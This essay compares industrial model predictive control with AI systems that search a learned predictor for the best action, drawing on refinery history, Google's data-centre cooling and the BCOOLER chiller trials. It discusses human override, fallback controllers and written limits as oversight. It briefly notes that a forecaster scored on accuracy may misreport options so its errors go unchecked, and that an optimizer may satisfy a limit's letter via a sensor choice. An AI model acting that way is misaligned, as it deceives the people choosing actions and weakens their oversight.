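# Model predictive control as a precedent for AI systems that search a predictor for the best action

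## How model predictive control works and why it is compared with AI predictors

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer forecasts how a physical system will respond to possible actions and finds the sequence of actions with the best forecast. The computer carries out only the first action in that sequence, then measures the system and starts again. Engineers developed MPC for power plants and oil refineries and later used it in food processing, cars and aerospace. An AI system that forecasts the results of possible actions and carries out the one with the best forecast has the same structure. Engineers have used MPC since the 1970s, so its record is evidence about such AI systems, though how good that evidence is depends on the details of how MPC works.

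Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a furnace, a building or a car. The quantities the controller may set, such as valve positions, are the manipulated variables. The measured quantities it tries to keep at a target or within a range, such as temperatures, are the controlled variables. Anything else that affects the plant, such as a change in the incoming crude oil, is a disturbance.

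### The loop

Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe the calculation that a commercial controller performs at each control interval. Leaving out some housekeeping, it goes like this:

1. Measure. The controller reads the current values of its variables and checks which sensors and valves are working.
2. Estimate the state. The state is the set of numbers from which, given the coming actions, the model can compute what happens next. Sensors are noisy and seldom cover all of it, so the controller infers the rest from recent readings and from the error in its last forecast.
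3. Forecast. The model computes what the plant would do under a candidate sequence of actions, as far ahead as the prediction horizon.
4. Optimize. A numerical routine finds the sequence with the lowest cost among those that respect the limits.
5. Apply the first action of that sequence.
6. Repeat at the next interval, with the forecast window moved forward by one step. This last habit gives the method its other name, receding horizon control.

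Forecasting and optimizing are one operation. If the model is simple enough, the routine solves algebraically for the best sequence of actions instead of trying candidates one by one.

The moves available to the controller depend on the state of each valve. If a valve is already fully open, the controller can only move it toward closed. If someone has disabled the controller's access to a valve, the controller treats that valve's position as another disturbance.

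A model predictive controller computes a whole plan but carries out only the first move. Seborg and colleagues (2011), in their textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*, ask why it computes the rest. The controller needs the later moves to judge the first one, since opening a steam valve wide may be right if the controller can close it again in time, and wrong otherwise. It discards them because a new measurement has arrived by the next interval, and a plan that uses it is usually better than the remainder of the old one.

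### The standard problem

The optimization in step 4 has a standard form, which Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, treats as the core of any MPC scheme. In lightly adapted notation, the computer solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;\; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \;+\; V_f(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0=\hat{x}, \qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \qquad u_k\in U, \qquad x_k\in X, \qquad x_N\in X_f .$$

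The index $k$ counts steps into the future, and $N$ is the prediction horizon. The plan is the list of actions $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$, where each $u_k$ holds a setting for every manipulated variable. The estimate of the present state is $\hat{x}$, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the states that the model $f$ forecasts from it. The stage cost $\ell$ penalizes each step, typically for distance from a target and for the effort of the action. The terminal cost $V_f$ scores the last forecast state and is used in place of the costs of all later steps.

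The remaining symbols are limits. $U$ contains the permitted actions, such as valve positions between shut and fully open. $X$ contains the permitted states. It also covers limits on measured outputs, such as a maximum temperature, because outputs depend on the state. The terminal constraint requires the final forecast state to lie in $X_f$. The controller finds the best sequence $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$, then applies its first action, $u_0^*$.

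*Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026), a paper on safety-critical control, writes the same problem with a double index, $x_{t+k|t}$, for the state at time $t+k$ as forecast at time $t$. The notation is clumsy, but it makes clear that the limits apply to forecast states. A hard constraint is a limit that the chosen plan must satisfy in the forecast, so the plant can still break it if the forecast is wrong. A soft constraint is a limit that the plan may break at a penalty.

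Commercial controllers use fairly similar objective functions. Qin and Badgwell found that every product in their survey minimized, at least approximately, a sum of four kinds of penalty: for controlled variables that stray from their desired path, for violations of output limits, for manipulated variables that sit away from their economic targets, and for abrupt moves. The engineer chooses how heavily to weight each penalty. Qin and Badgwell rank preventing violations of the limits first among a controller's aims, ahead of reaching any target.

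Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that MPC simplifies a harder problem. The ideal controller would minimize expected cost over an unlimited future by computing a policy, a rule that gives the right action in every state that chance might produce. Nobody can solve that problem in general. MPC plans only $N$ steps ahead, starts only from the plant's current state, and in its most common version (nominal MPC) uses a deterministic model, which gives a single forecast. With such a model, a fixed list of actions is enough, because the plan contains no surprises to respond to. The next measurement picks up any departure from the forecast. Stochastic and robust versions of MPC include uncertainty in the forecast, which makes the calculation harder.

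### A tank, worked by hand

Suppose the liquid in a tank is 3 units above its target, and a valve can change the level by at most 1 unit per step. If $x_k$ is the excess above the target at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the drop the valve produces in that step, the model is $x_{k+1}=x_k-u_k$ with $-1\le u_k\le 1$. The penalty for each state, including the last, is the square of the excess, and the horizon is two steps.

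The starting excess contributes $3^2=9$ whatever the controller does. If it drains at the full rate for both steps, the forecast levels are 2 and 1 and the total is $9+4+1=14$. Draining for one step and then holding gives $9+4+4=17$, holding and then draining gives $9+9+4=22$, and doing nothing gives 27. Draining at a fraction of the full rate can't bring the total below 14, because more draining always lowers the total while the level is above target. The controller therefore plans to drain at the full rate for both steps, and it carries out the first step of that plan.

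During that step, some liquid flows in that the model didn't account for, so the sensor reads 2.4 instead of the forecast 2. The controller drops the rest of its plan and solves the problem again from 2.4. The best sequence is still to drain twice, now with forecast levels of 1.4 and 0.4 and a cost of 7.88. If no more liquid arrives, the next measurement is 1.4, and the new plan is to drain 1 and then 0.4, which reaches the target exactly. This is the first plan in which the valve limit doesn't constrain the second move.

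If the inflow continues at 0.4 per step, a controller that only restarts from each new measurement will reduce the excess to 0.4 and hold it there, because at every step it drains the excess it measures while the inflow adds another 0.4. The estimation step can correct this by using the gap between the measured and forecast levels, $2.4-2=0.4$, as an estimate of the inflow. Once the controller adds this estimate to the model, so that $x_{k+1}=x_k-u_k+0.4$, the level reaches the target and stays there. Seborg and colleagues describe a related correction, common in industry, that adds the latest gap between measurement and forecast to the forecast for every future step.

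The tank example is too simple to show the benefit of a long horizon, because a controller that predicts only one step ahead would have made the same first move. A longer horizon helps when actions take effect late or when several variables affect one another, as is normal in chemical plants.

### From the 1960s to the refinery

Model predictive control was proposed before computers were fast enough to run it. Grüne credits its first presentation to a 1963 paper by Propoi on linear programming in automatic control, and adds that others reinvented it several times by the end of the 1960s. In a 1967 textbook on optimal control, Lee and Markus described the whole loop: measure the state, compute a plan very rapidly, use the first portion of it for a short time, then measure and compute again. The obstacle was computing the plan quickly enough, but many chemical processes take minutes or hours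 to respond, which gave slow computers enough time.

The process industries also had reason to want a new control method, because the leading theory of the 1960s, linear quadratic Gaussian control, did not account for operating limits. It minimized squared deviations over an infinite time horizon and had thousands of applications elsewhere. But a process unit is often most profitable at a point where several limits meet, and a controller that cannot represent those limits is of little use there. Qin and Badgwell give this as one of several reasons the theory was so little used in refineries, but they suspect that culture mattered more, because plant engineers either had never encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

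Two industrial groups developed model predictive control independently. In France, Richalet and colleagues presented a method in 1976 whose software was called IDCOM, for "identification and command". The method forecast each output as a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights fitted to test data from the plant, and searched for good inputs with an iterative procedure that could check the limits as it ran. They had used it on a distillation column, a power plant's steam generator and a PVC plant.

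The other method was dynamic matrix control (DMC), first applied at Shell Oil in 1973. The dynamic matrix is a table of numbers that relate each future move of the inputs to each future change in the outputs. Finding the best plan with this table is a least-squares problem, and an engineer could do most of the arithmetic beforehand. Because the controller applies only the first move of the plan, the computer had to store only the first row of the resulting matrix of gains.

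Accounts differ on who should get credit for DMC. Qin and Badgwell credit engineers at Shell. Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, credit Charles Cutler alone and print his doctoral proposal of August 1969 as proof. The proposal contains most of the method: planned future moves, feedback to compensate for forecast errors, and an allowance for the limited range of a valve. The first trial came about partly through luck, when workers struck at Shell's New Orleans refinery in 1973. Cutler was then managing its catalytic cracking department, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. He wrote in a 2010 letter that he spent three or four months locked in, wrote the program, and did not need anyone's permission to test it.

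Early DMC handled limits ad hoc, adding an extra equation to push a forecast input back when it came too close to a limit. In 1983 Cutler, Morshedi and Haydel presented QDMC, which put the limits on inputs and outputs directly into a quadratic program, an optimization with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. For a linear model, this problem is convex, meaning that any local optimum is also a global one, so standard software finds the true optimum. One early application controlled the temperature of a stream at three points by adjusting the fuel-gas pressure at three burners of a furnace. From QDMC on, the MPC problem had essentially the form set out above.

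### Where the controller sits in a plant

An MPC controller is one of several layers that together run a refinery. In the typical arrangement Qin and Badgwell describe, a plant-wide optimizer at the top works out the most economical steady operating conditions for every unit about once a day. Below it, a local optimizer for each unit refines those conditions every hour, often with a more detailed model. Next, the MPC controller moves its unit toward those conditions every minute or so while keeping variables inside their limits. At the bottom, simple feedback loops act every second to hold individual flows, pressures, temperatures and levels at the values the MPC layer sets. Most of these are PID loops, which adjust a valve in proportion to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. They don't forecast in the sense used here.

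Richalet's group pointed out that a steadier temperature is worth little in itself. It is profitable because it lets the layer above set the target closer to a limit without crossing it.

Two features of the stack matter for a comparison with AI. First, the controller's objective comes from outside it, as targets and weights in physical units, so the controller does not determine what the refinery is for. Second, the plant can fall back on its basic control loops and operators. When a critical measurement fails, two of the products in the survey, DMC-plus and RMPCT, immediately turn themselves off and leave the unit to them. Some of MPC's good record may therefore be due to this arrangement rather than to MPC itself.

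### The same loop around a predictor

A conditional predictor is a system that forecasts an outcome given a stated action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the notation $F(Y \mid A=a)$ for such a forecast: the probabilities of the various outcomes $Y$ if the action is $a$. The simplest way to turn a predictor of this kind into something that acts is to score each candidate action by its forecast and carry out the winner. With $v(Y)$ for the value that the designer puts on an outcome and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of candidates, the rule is

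$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,v(Y)\mid A=a\,\big].$$

This is the argmax loop. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the forecast probabilities, and "argmax" means the option at which a quantity is largest. The loop corresponds to the MPC problem as follows.

| Part | MPC problem | Argmax loop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Estimated state $\hat{x}$ | Description of the situation that the predictor receives |
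| Forecaster | Model $f$ of one plant | Conditional predictor $F(Y\mid A=a)$ |
| Options | Action sequences, each action in $U$ | Candidate actions in $\mathcal{A}$ |
| Score | Stage costs plus terminal cost, to minimize | Value $v(Y)$, to maximize |
| Limits | $U$, $X$ and $X_f$ | None, unless the designer adds them |
| Search | Numerical optimization | Comparison of listed or sampled candidates |
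| After acting | Measure and solve again | Stop, or start again |

The match is closer than the table makes it look. Reiter and colleagues rewrite MPC by fixing the first action at some value $a$ and letting $Q(\hat{x},a)$ be the lowest forecast cost of any permitted plan that begins with it. The controller then applies

$$\arg\min_{a} \; Q(\hat{x},a).$$

Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative, so model predictive control (MPC) is an argmax loop in which each action is scored as if the best possible actions will follow it. Limits can be included in the score by giving forbidden states an infinite cost. Some MPC programs also search the way one would expect an AI system built around a predictor to search. In random shooting, the computer draws action sequences at random, simulates each one and compares their costs.

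The mathematics of MPC also applies beyond physical equipment such as valves and furnaces. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, sets up the MPC problem with state and action spaces that can be arbitrary sets. He shows that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has nearly the same architecture as an MPC controller. AlphaZero looks ahead a limited number of moves, scores the final positions with a trained network, and plays the first move of the best line. He notes that AlphaZero differs in planning against an opponent, and that the two would be more alike if the opponent were fixed and predictable. He also warns that his treatment of stability, the property control engineers care about most, may not be meaningful for games and other discrete problems. The shared structure justifies comparing MPC with the argmax loop, but it doesn't show that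 the loop inherits MPC's other properties, including its stability guarantees.

An MPC model is an equation that engineers have fitted to data, and it gains nothing from the controller's choice, whereas a human expert or an AI system trained on the accuracy of its forecasts might. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes decision markets, where experts forecast what would follow from each course of action and a decision maker uses those forecasts to choose one. The forecasts thereby influence both which outcome occurs and which forecasts anyone can check, since only the chosen action produces an outcome to compare with its forecast. If a forecaster makes a good option look bad and the decision maker rejects it, the error may never be discovered.

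*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this decision problem to Othman and Sandholm, who introduced it in 2010 and proved an impossibility result about using such forecasts to take optimal actions. The paper also reports two ways around the difficulty. The decision maker can randomize, giving every action some chance of selection, which restores accurate forecasts but sometimes means taking actions that look bad. Or the decision maker can let the expert choose the action and pay in proportion to the result, which makes the expert more than a forecaster. Control engineers do something similar to randomizing before they switch a controller on. In a supervised plant test, they deliberately move each manipulated variable within a range the plant can tolerate to learn its effects. The equivalent is not obvious for a predictor whose candidate actions include signing a contract or publishing a program.

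Some AI researchers now propose MPC by name. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University on April 1, Yann LeCun (2026) advised fellow AI scientists to abandon reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards or penalties its actions bring, in favor of MPC. His version would use a world model (a learned model that predicts how a situation changes after an action) and "guardrail objectives" to implement safety constraints. He would still use reinforcement learning when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. His company, AMI Labs, lists industrial process control first among its intended applications.

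The precedent is strongest in a refinery, where the new predictor would take over a job that MPC already does, with the same valves and sensors. But most of the interest in AI predictors is in systems with an open-ended action space, where nobody has listed the possible actions in advance and an action could be any text, program or tool call. MPC earned its record with models of particular plants, a known list of valves, a new measurement about every minute, and limits that an engineer could write down as numbers. Which of these conditions made MPC succeed, and which would still hold for a general predictor with an open-ended action space?

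## What deployed controllers have achieved

### Installations

The best-known count of MPC installations comes from Qin and Badgwell's survey of the companies that sell the software. These vendors reported a total of more than 4,600 applications through 1999, about twice the figure for 1995. Of the applications they classified by industry, 67% were in oil refining. Many of the rest were in petrochemical and chemical plants, with smaller numbers in paper mills, food processing, vehicles and aerospace.

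The total is rough because each vendor decided what to count as an application. A controller that runs an entire chemical plant counts once, and an engine controller that a carmaker has copied into several thousand cars may also count once. The total excludes the many controllers that ExxonMobil, DuPont and other licensees built for themselves. Some applications had a single variable. The largest, at a plant that makes olefins (the raw material for many plastics), had 603 outputs and 283 inputs.

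Only 93 of the applications, about 2%, used nonlinear models, and these tended to be smaller in size and scope than the linear ones. With a linear model, the search can find the true optimum, as in QDMC, and an engineer can check the model one input and one output at a time. Neural networks offer neither advantage, so most of the industrial record comes from much simpler predictors than the ones used in AI.

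Evidence about the benefits of deployed controllers is weaker than evidence about how many there are. Richalet's group reported $150,000 a year from one refinery column and $220,000 a year in energy savings from two columns in a PVC plant. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* puts the usual payback time at months, and in some cases weeks. But such estimates depend on a guess at what the plant would have earned without the controller. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) points out that the original baseline often no longer applies after a few years because the process has changed. It also cites a survey of the field that criticized industry's economic assessments for relying on oversimplified assumptions.

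In March 2018, the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control asked its 77 members to rate a list of control technologies, and 66 replied. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 62% thought MPC already had a high impact in practice and 85% expected it to have one in future, the highest score for any technology on the list. (The article gives the horizon as five years in one place and ten in another.) For present impact, PID loops scored 91% and adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as the plant changes, scored 18%. About half of the respondents had worked in process control, where MPC began, but those with aerospace or automotive backgrounds rated it just as highly. The poll is good evidence of MPC's reputation among specialists, but it includes no measurements from any plant.

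### Controllers that operators turn off

A count of installations includes controllers that no longer run. According to an Oil & Gas Journal article, a Shell survey found that advanced controllers were in service 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon found 77%. But the same article reports that 25% of installations fail within months of commissioning and that another 40%, with inadequate support and no monitoring, fail within about three years. It adds that many controllers deliver only half their original value by then.

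Control Global, a trade magazine, reports that plants turn off about 65% of advanced-control projects in their second and third years if nobody regularly maintains the models. The Oil & Gas Journal's figures of 25% and 40% also add up to 65%, so the two publications may be repeating one original estimate. The Oil & Gas Journal article is also the first half of a case for monitoring software, which makes its figures somewhat less reliable. These figures are too uncertain to use as a failure rate for MPC, but users describe the same problem.

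Forbes and colleagues include engineers from Honeywell, which sells these controllers, and from Saudi Aramco, which maintains more than 100 of them at 20 facilities. They attribute the decline to a different feedstock, worn equipment and instruments, or a new operating strategy. The controller keeps forecasting from a model of the plant as it was before the change. In a Japanese survey that they cite, 33% of MPC users called responding to deterioration a major problem.

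Operators can also leave a controller on but set its limits so tight that it can adjust very little. In *Switching off*, Boder describes visiting a refinery's catalytic cracking unit, where several predictive controllers ran under an optimizer that had been off for a long time. Over the years, the operators had narrowed the permitted range of nearly every flow, temperature and pressure until the optimizer had nothing left to adjust. Boder, a consultant with 39 years of experience, calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. An operator who narrows a valve's range from 20–80% open to 49–51% has in effect set the valve by hand, but the controller still counts as running. Uptime figures therefore overstate how much the controllers do. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025) compares an ideal controller's limits with those operators apply at the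 Slovnaft refinery, where one controller handles 47 variables. Some of the operators' limits are looser than the ideal and some are tighter, and the difference can affect profit.

Operators sometimes respond to a correct decision that looks wrong. Forbes and colleagues give an example from the drying section of a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. With two separate feedback loops, one loop brings its moisture back exactly to target, while the other reaches its steam pressure limit and leaves its moisture well off. The predictive controller handles both moistures together, so once the second pressure reaches its limit, it lets the first moisture drift below target to bring the second closer. To an operator used to single loops, this looks like an overreaction. A refinery controller may have hundreds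 of inputs and outputs, compared with two of each in this example.

An operator who doesn't understand a controller's move may turn the controller off for the rest of the shift, and the next shift may leave it off too. *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time* (Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira, 2013) lists the causes of disuse on 11 polymer production lines. They include operators' hesitation to restart a controller when they don't know why someone stopped it, as well as poor models, broken instruments and engineers who had moved on.

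Engineers disagree about who is to blame for low use. Boder recommends training in most cases, and Forbes and colleagues report that Saudi Aramco's controllers get clearly more use at plants where operators attend basic training and talk regularly with the engineers, though better-run plants may also do more of both. *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, treats the operators as customers. On this view, low use means that operators don't find the controllers useful, and a clamped limit usually points to a missing or faulty part of the model. Boder's list of causes partly supports this view, since it includes wrong models, as well as constraints that the designers left out because they never asked the operators.

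The problem also occurs with newer learned controllers. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that has managed machine-learning controllers in car factories since 2023, with more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. The system scores each controller before deploying it, partly on a measure of operator trust that penalizes changes to setpoints. At one factory, engineers disabled this check for six months. Operators then overrode 23% of the deployed controllers, although every controller had met the thresholds for accuracy and product quality.

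Operators can also trust the controller too much. Forbes and colleagues warn that some hand over all responsibility to it and then blame it for every problem. A guest in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* says that new operators who rely only on the controller may not be competent to run the unit when someone has to turn the controller off.

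Software can take over part of the supervision, but progress has been slow. In 2003, Qin and Badgwell wrote that commercial products lacked a method to tell whether a model had seriously deteriorated since commissioning. Vendors have since added monitoring and retesting tools, but automatic detection and repair is still a research subject. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) presents a new method and tests it in three experiments on a simulated district heating network.

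MPC's industrial record depends heavily on people who could run the process by hand and tell when the controller's move looked wrong. They were sometimes mistaken, but they also caught bad models and missing limits. An AI system would lack this check if nobody else could carry out or judge its actions.

### Google's data centers

The closest precedent for an AI system that searches a learned predictor is the system that controls cooling in Google's data centers. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a version that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, which operators reviewed and entered themselves. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that following the recommendations took too much effort, and they asked whether the system could act on its own. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial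 control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controls the equipment directly.

Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks forecast how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination with the lowest forecast energy use among those that meet the safety constraints and sends it to the data center. The local control system there checks it before carrying it out. Like MPC, the software searches a predictor for the best action within limits and repeats the search with fresh measurements.

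Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The software estimates its uncertainty about each possible action, of which there are billions, and discards those in which it has low confidence.
- Two layers of checks stand between the chosen action and the equipment. The cloud software compares the action with a list of constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system then applies its own list.
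- The cloud software and the physical equipment stay in constant communication.
- Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
- After a violation, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
- The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- The ordinary rules and heuristics remain available to run the cooling.
- Human operators can override the AI at any time.

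Only the uncertainty estimate depends on the quality of the predictor. The other seven safeguards would work much the same way with any controller, including a bad one, as long as someone has written down the constraints and the old rules can still cool the building.

The designers also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the energy savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

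At launch the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%, and the training data had grown from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger improvement to the additional data. However, their baseline is the same data centers before AI control, and no data center ran under the old rules over the same months for comparison. Changes in weather, computing load or equipment could account for some of the 30%.

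The search found at least one strategy that the operators had not expected. In winter, it used the cold to produce colder water than usual, which lowered the energy needed for cooling. One of the operators praised this publicly. The strategy is easy to check because thermometers and electricity meters in the same building measure its effects.

### BCOOLER

BCOOLER, a later system from the same line of work, has a published algorithm and a better test. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its use at two sites, in work done with Trane, a building controls supplier. One site was a university where a single plant cooled several buildings, and the other was a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, BCOOLER controlled the chiller plant, the machinery that cools the water circulating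 through the buildings. Hand-written rules had previously decided which machines to run and at what settings.

An action consists of 12 settings, such as the water temperature for each chiller (between 40 and 52 °F at one site), the flow of a pump or the number of cooling towers in use. Every five minutes BCOOLER performs these steps:

1. It generates about 100,000 candidate actions that respect all the limits on the settings themselves. Most are close to the current settings and a few are further away.
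2. Ten neural networks forecast the consequences of each candidate over the next 15 minutes: the average power use, and the highest or lowest value that each limited measurement will reach. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order, so their forecasts differ.
3. It drops every candidate whose forecast breaks a limit. To be cautious, it adds the networks' disagreement to the forecast first.
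4. It scores the remaining candidates by forecast power use and disagreement, and sends one to the plant.

For a candidate $a$, let $\mu_E(a)$ be the average of the ten power forecasts and $\sigma_E(a)$ their standard deviation. Let $\mu_c(a)$ and $\sigma_c(a)$ be the same quantities for a measurement with an upper limit $u_c$. A candidate survives the third step if

$$\mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a)\le u_c$$

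for every such measurement, with the signs reversed for lower limits. In 95% of cycles BCOOLER then chooses

$$a^*=\arg\min_a \;\big[\mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a)\big].$$

In the other 5% it explores by picking at random from the surviving candidates, with higher probability for those with low $\mu_E(a)-\sigma_E(a)$. Disagreement therefore makes an action less likely to be chosen in normal operation and more likely to be chosen during exploration.

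Suppose the forecasts for one candidate average 400 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 5, and those for another average 395 with a standard deviation of 20. In normal operation the scores are 405 and 415, so BCOOLER chooses the first, even though the second has the lower average forecast. When it explores, the scores are 395 and 375, so BCOOLER is more likely to choose the second. Trying it produces new training data for the networks, which BCOOLER retrains every day.

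#### The trials

The two tests each lasted three months, while the weather was changing between warm and cool. BCOOLER and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of busy and quiet days. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count toward the other's results. They also compared each hour only with hours that had similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand.

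BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other, while keeping the occupants about as comfortable. It saved the most energy in cool weather and at low demand. On hot days with high demand, the machines were running near full capacity, which left BCOOLER fewer choices. Trane had tuned its rules before the test, so an average building might save more.

These savings are smaller than the 30% reported for the data centers, but the evidence for them is much stronger because the old controller ran at the same site in the same months. The two results don't show how much of the 30% came from the weaker comparison, since the buildings and baselines also differed. Engineers fixed software, cleaned data and revised limits during the BCOOLER tests, so the 9% and 13% savings include the effects of their work as well as the program.

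Other live tests were small. Luo and colleagues note that most research on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling is done only in simulation. The exceptions they name include a single room in an office building, one floor of another, and the water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses.

#### Writing down the limits

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It always met the action limits because it never generated a candidate action that broke one, but it met the measurement limits only if its forecasts were right.

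The facility managers had never had to write such a list. They could easily recognize bad situations but found it very hard to list them all in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, so at certain times no candidate action satisfied them all and BCOOLER had nothing to send. In other cases, the old rule-based controller took acceptable actions that the list prohibited for BCOOLER. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both controllers broke them. The engineers found these problems one at a time by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and resolved them with Trane.

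All this happened in a plant with 12 settings and decades of practice in running similar machines. A system with an open-ended action space has no comparable list of settings to start from, and often no older controller whose decisions could reveal a mistake in such a list.

One of BCOOLER's improvements depended on which sensor was used to define a limit. The supply water was to be no warmer than 45 °F, as measured by a sensor in the main pipe. The sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water that the main sensor read as 43 °F. BCOOLER saved energy by setting the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading low, the water was warmer than the managers wanted, even though the reading met the limit.

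#### Forecasts that ignored the actions

The early neural networks forecast power use well but were nearly useless for choosing actions. Their first training data came from less than a year of operation under the old rules, which had kept many settings the same throughout, so a network could forecast accurately from the weather and demand alone. The search had to compare 100,000 actions, but when the engineers changed the action in the input, the forecast often did not change at all. The usual measure of accuracy, the average squared error on recorded data, did not reveal this problem.

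The engineers found the fault with a different test. They changed one setting in a recorded situation and compared the change in the forecast with what experts and the plant's own data led them to expect. For example, running two chillers at low demand should use more power than running one. They combined a few dozen such checks into a single score and made it the main criterion for deploying a new network.

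To correct the fault, the engineers reduced the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and used different inputs for different groups of forecasts. Some relationships were still missing, including the effect of the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power. One remedy was to train only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. Some of these changes increased the average squared error, which the engineers accepted because the forecasts then responded correctly to the actions.

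#### Reinforcement learning or MPC

Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER reinforcement learning and contrast it with MPC, which they say requires engineers to develop and maintain a detailed physical model of each building. That may be true of MPC in buildings, but it isn't true of MPC in refineries. Qin and Badgwell found that most industrial controllers use models fitted to test data from the plant, as BCOOLER's networks are.

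The two methods share most of the loop, including the finite horizon, the limits, and the new measurement after each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) places MPC, reinforcement learning, and PID control in one engineering tradition, as ways to compute and carry out a policy under different constraints on information and computing.

MPC forecasts the plant step by step under a whole sequence of moves, whereas BCOOLER's networks forecast the result of one action without computing the states in between. The networks learned from records of what followed each action, so their forecasts rely on later actions resembling those in the records. This probably matters little for BCOOLER, because a forecast covers only three five-minute steps. It would matter more for a system that has to act hours before the benefit appears.

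### The jobs that went to predictive controllers

Engineers have been selective about where they use these controllers, and Samad and colleagues explain the economics. A chemical reactor may make products worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which easily pays for a controller designed for that reactor and an on-site engineer to maintain it. If the controller performs badly, the engineer can change it. Cars and implanted medical devices, by contrast, are made in many thousands of identical copies, and a mistake in the controller means a recall.

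Certification slows adoption too. At the time of their article, MPC was running refineries and paper machines, while airliners still flew on PID loops whose settings vary with flight conditions. Not every industrial site has adopted MPC either. Schofield (2025) reports in *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN* that the physics laboratory's technical infrastructure still relies mostly on classical control. Some automated insulin pumps do use MPC, but the task is narrow: a sensor reads the patient's glucose every few minutes, and the controller sets the insulin dose.

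Engineers also selected which decisions to give the controllers. BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller that has just stopped should stay off for about two hours, so the engineers wrote a separate rule for the number of chillers. They excluded the order in which the chillers take turns from the experiment because its effects appear over weeks. The published savings therefore come from the decisions whose results are quickest to measure.

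The record also mostly leaves out the hardest moments, because the controllers are often off during them. The commercial product DMC-plus requires some quantities that build up over time, such as the level in a tank, to be steady by the end of the plan. If a large disturbance makes this impossible, the controller shuts itself off with a warning. Boder describes operators taking manual control during major disturbances and shutdowns. BCOOLER returned the plant to the old rules whenever it broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action, and a person had to flip a switch before it could resume. The car factories report no safety incidents from machine-learning control, but PID loops take over there while a new model awaits validation.

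These arrangements are sensible, but they make the safety record hard to interpret. Accidents are most likely in unusual conditions, when something else has often already taken over from the predictive controller. Samad and colleagues note that companies keep many applications confidential, and companies have even less reason to publish failures. There is hardly any record of predictive controllers running without a simpler system ready to replace them.

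## Where the forecasting model comes from

Before a predictive controller is used to move a refinery's valves, engineers spend days moving the valves themselves to see how the plant responds. They run these tests because the controller's model has to forecast what will happen when an input is changed, and a plant's ordinary operating records are a poor guide to that. In *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou report that testing the plant and fitting the model often take more than half the time of an MPC project.

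### The plant test

In the procedure that Qin and Badgwell describe, engineers first decide which quantities the controller should hold, which it may manipulate, and which disturbances it can measure. They then run a short pretest, stepping each manipulated variable to adjust the instruments and basic control loops and to see how long the plant takes to settle.

During the plant test itself, engineers usually move one input at a time, or a few, and keep the others fixed. They step each input 8 to 15 times, making the steps large enough that the response is at least six times the noise. The test runs day and night for 5 to 15 days, and engineers monitor it throughout. Operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation, but they may not make correlated moves. If an operator opened a second valve every time the test opened the first, engineers couldn't tell from the data which valve had caused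 which effect.

Many tests use a pseudo-random binary sequence, in which the input switches between two values at irregular intervals. Darby and colleagues recommend intervals from 10% to 125% of the time the plant takes to settle, averaging about a third of that time. Short intervals show the plant's fast responses, and long ones show where it settles. The changes in input also have to be large enough to overcome friction in the valves.

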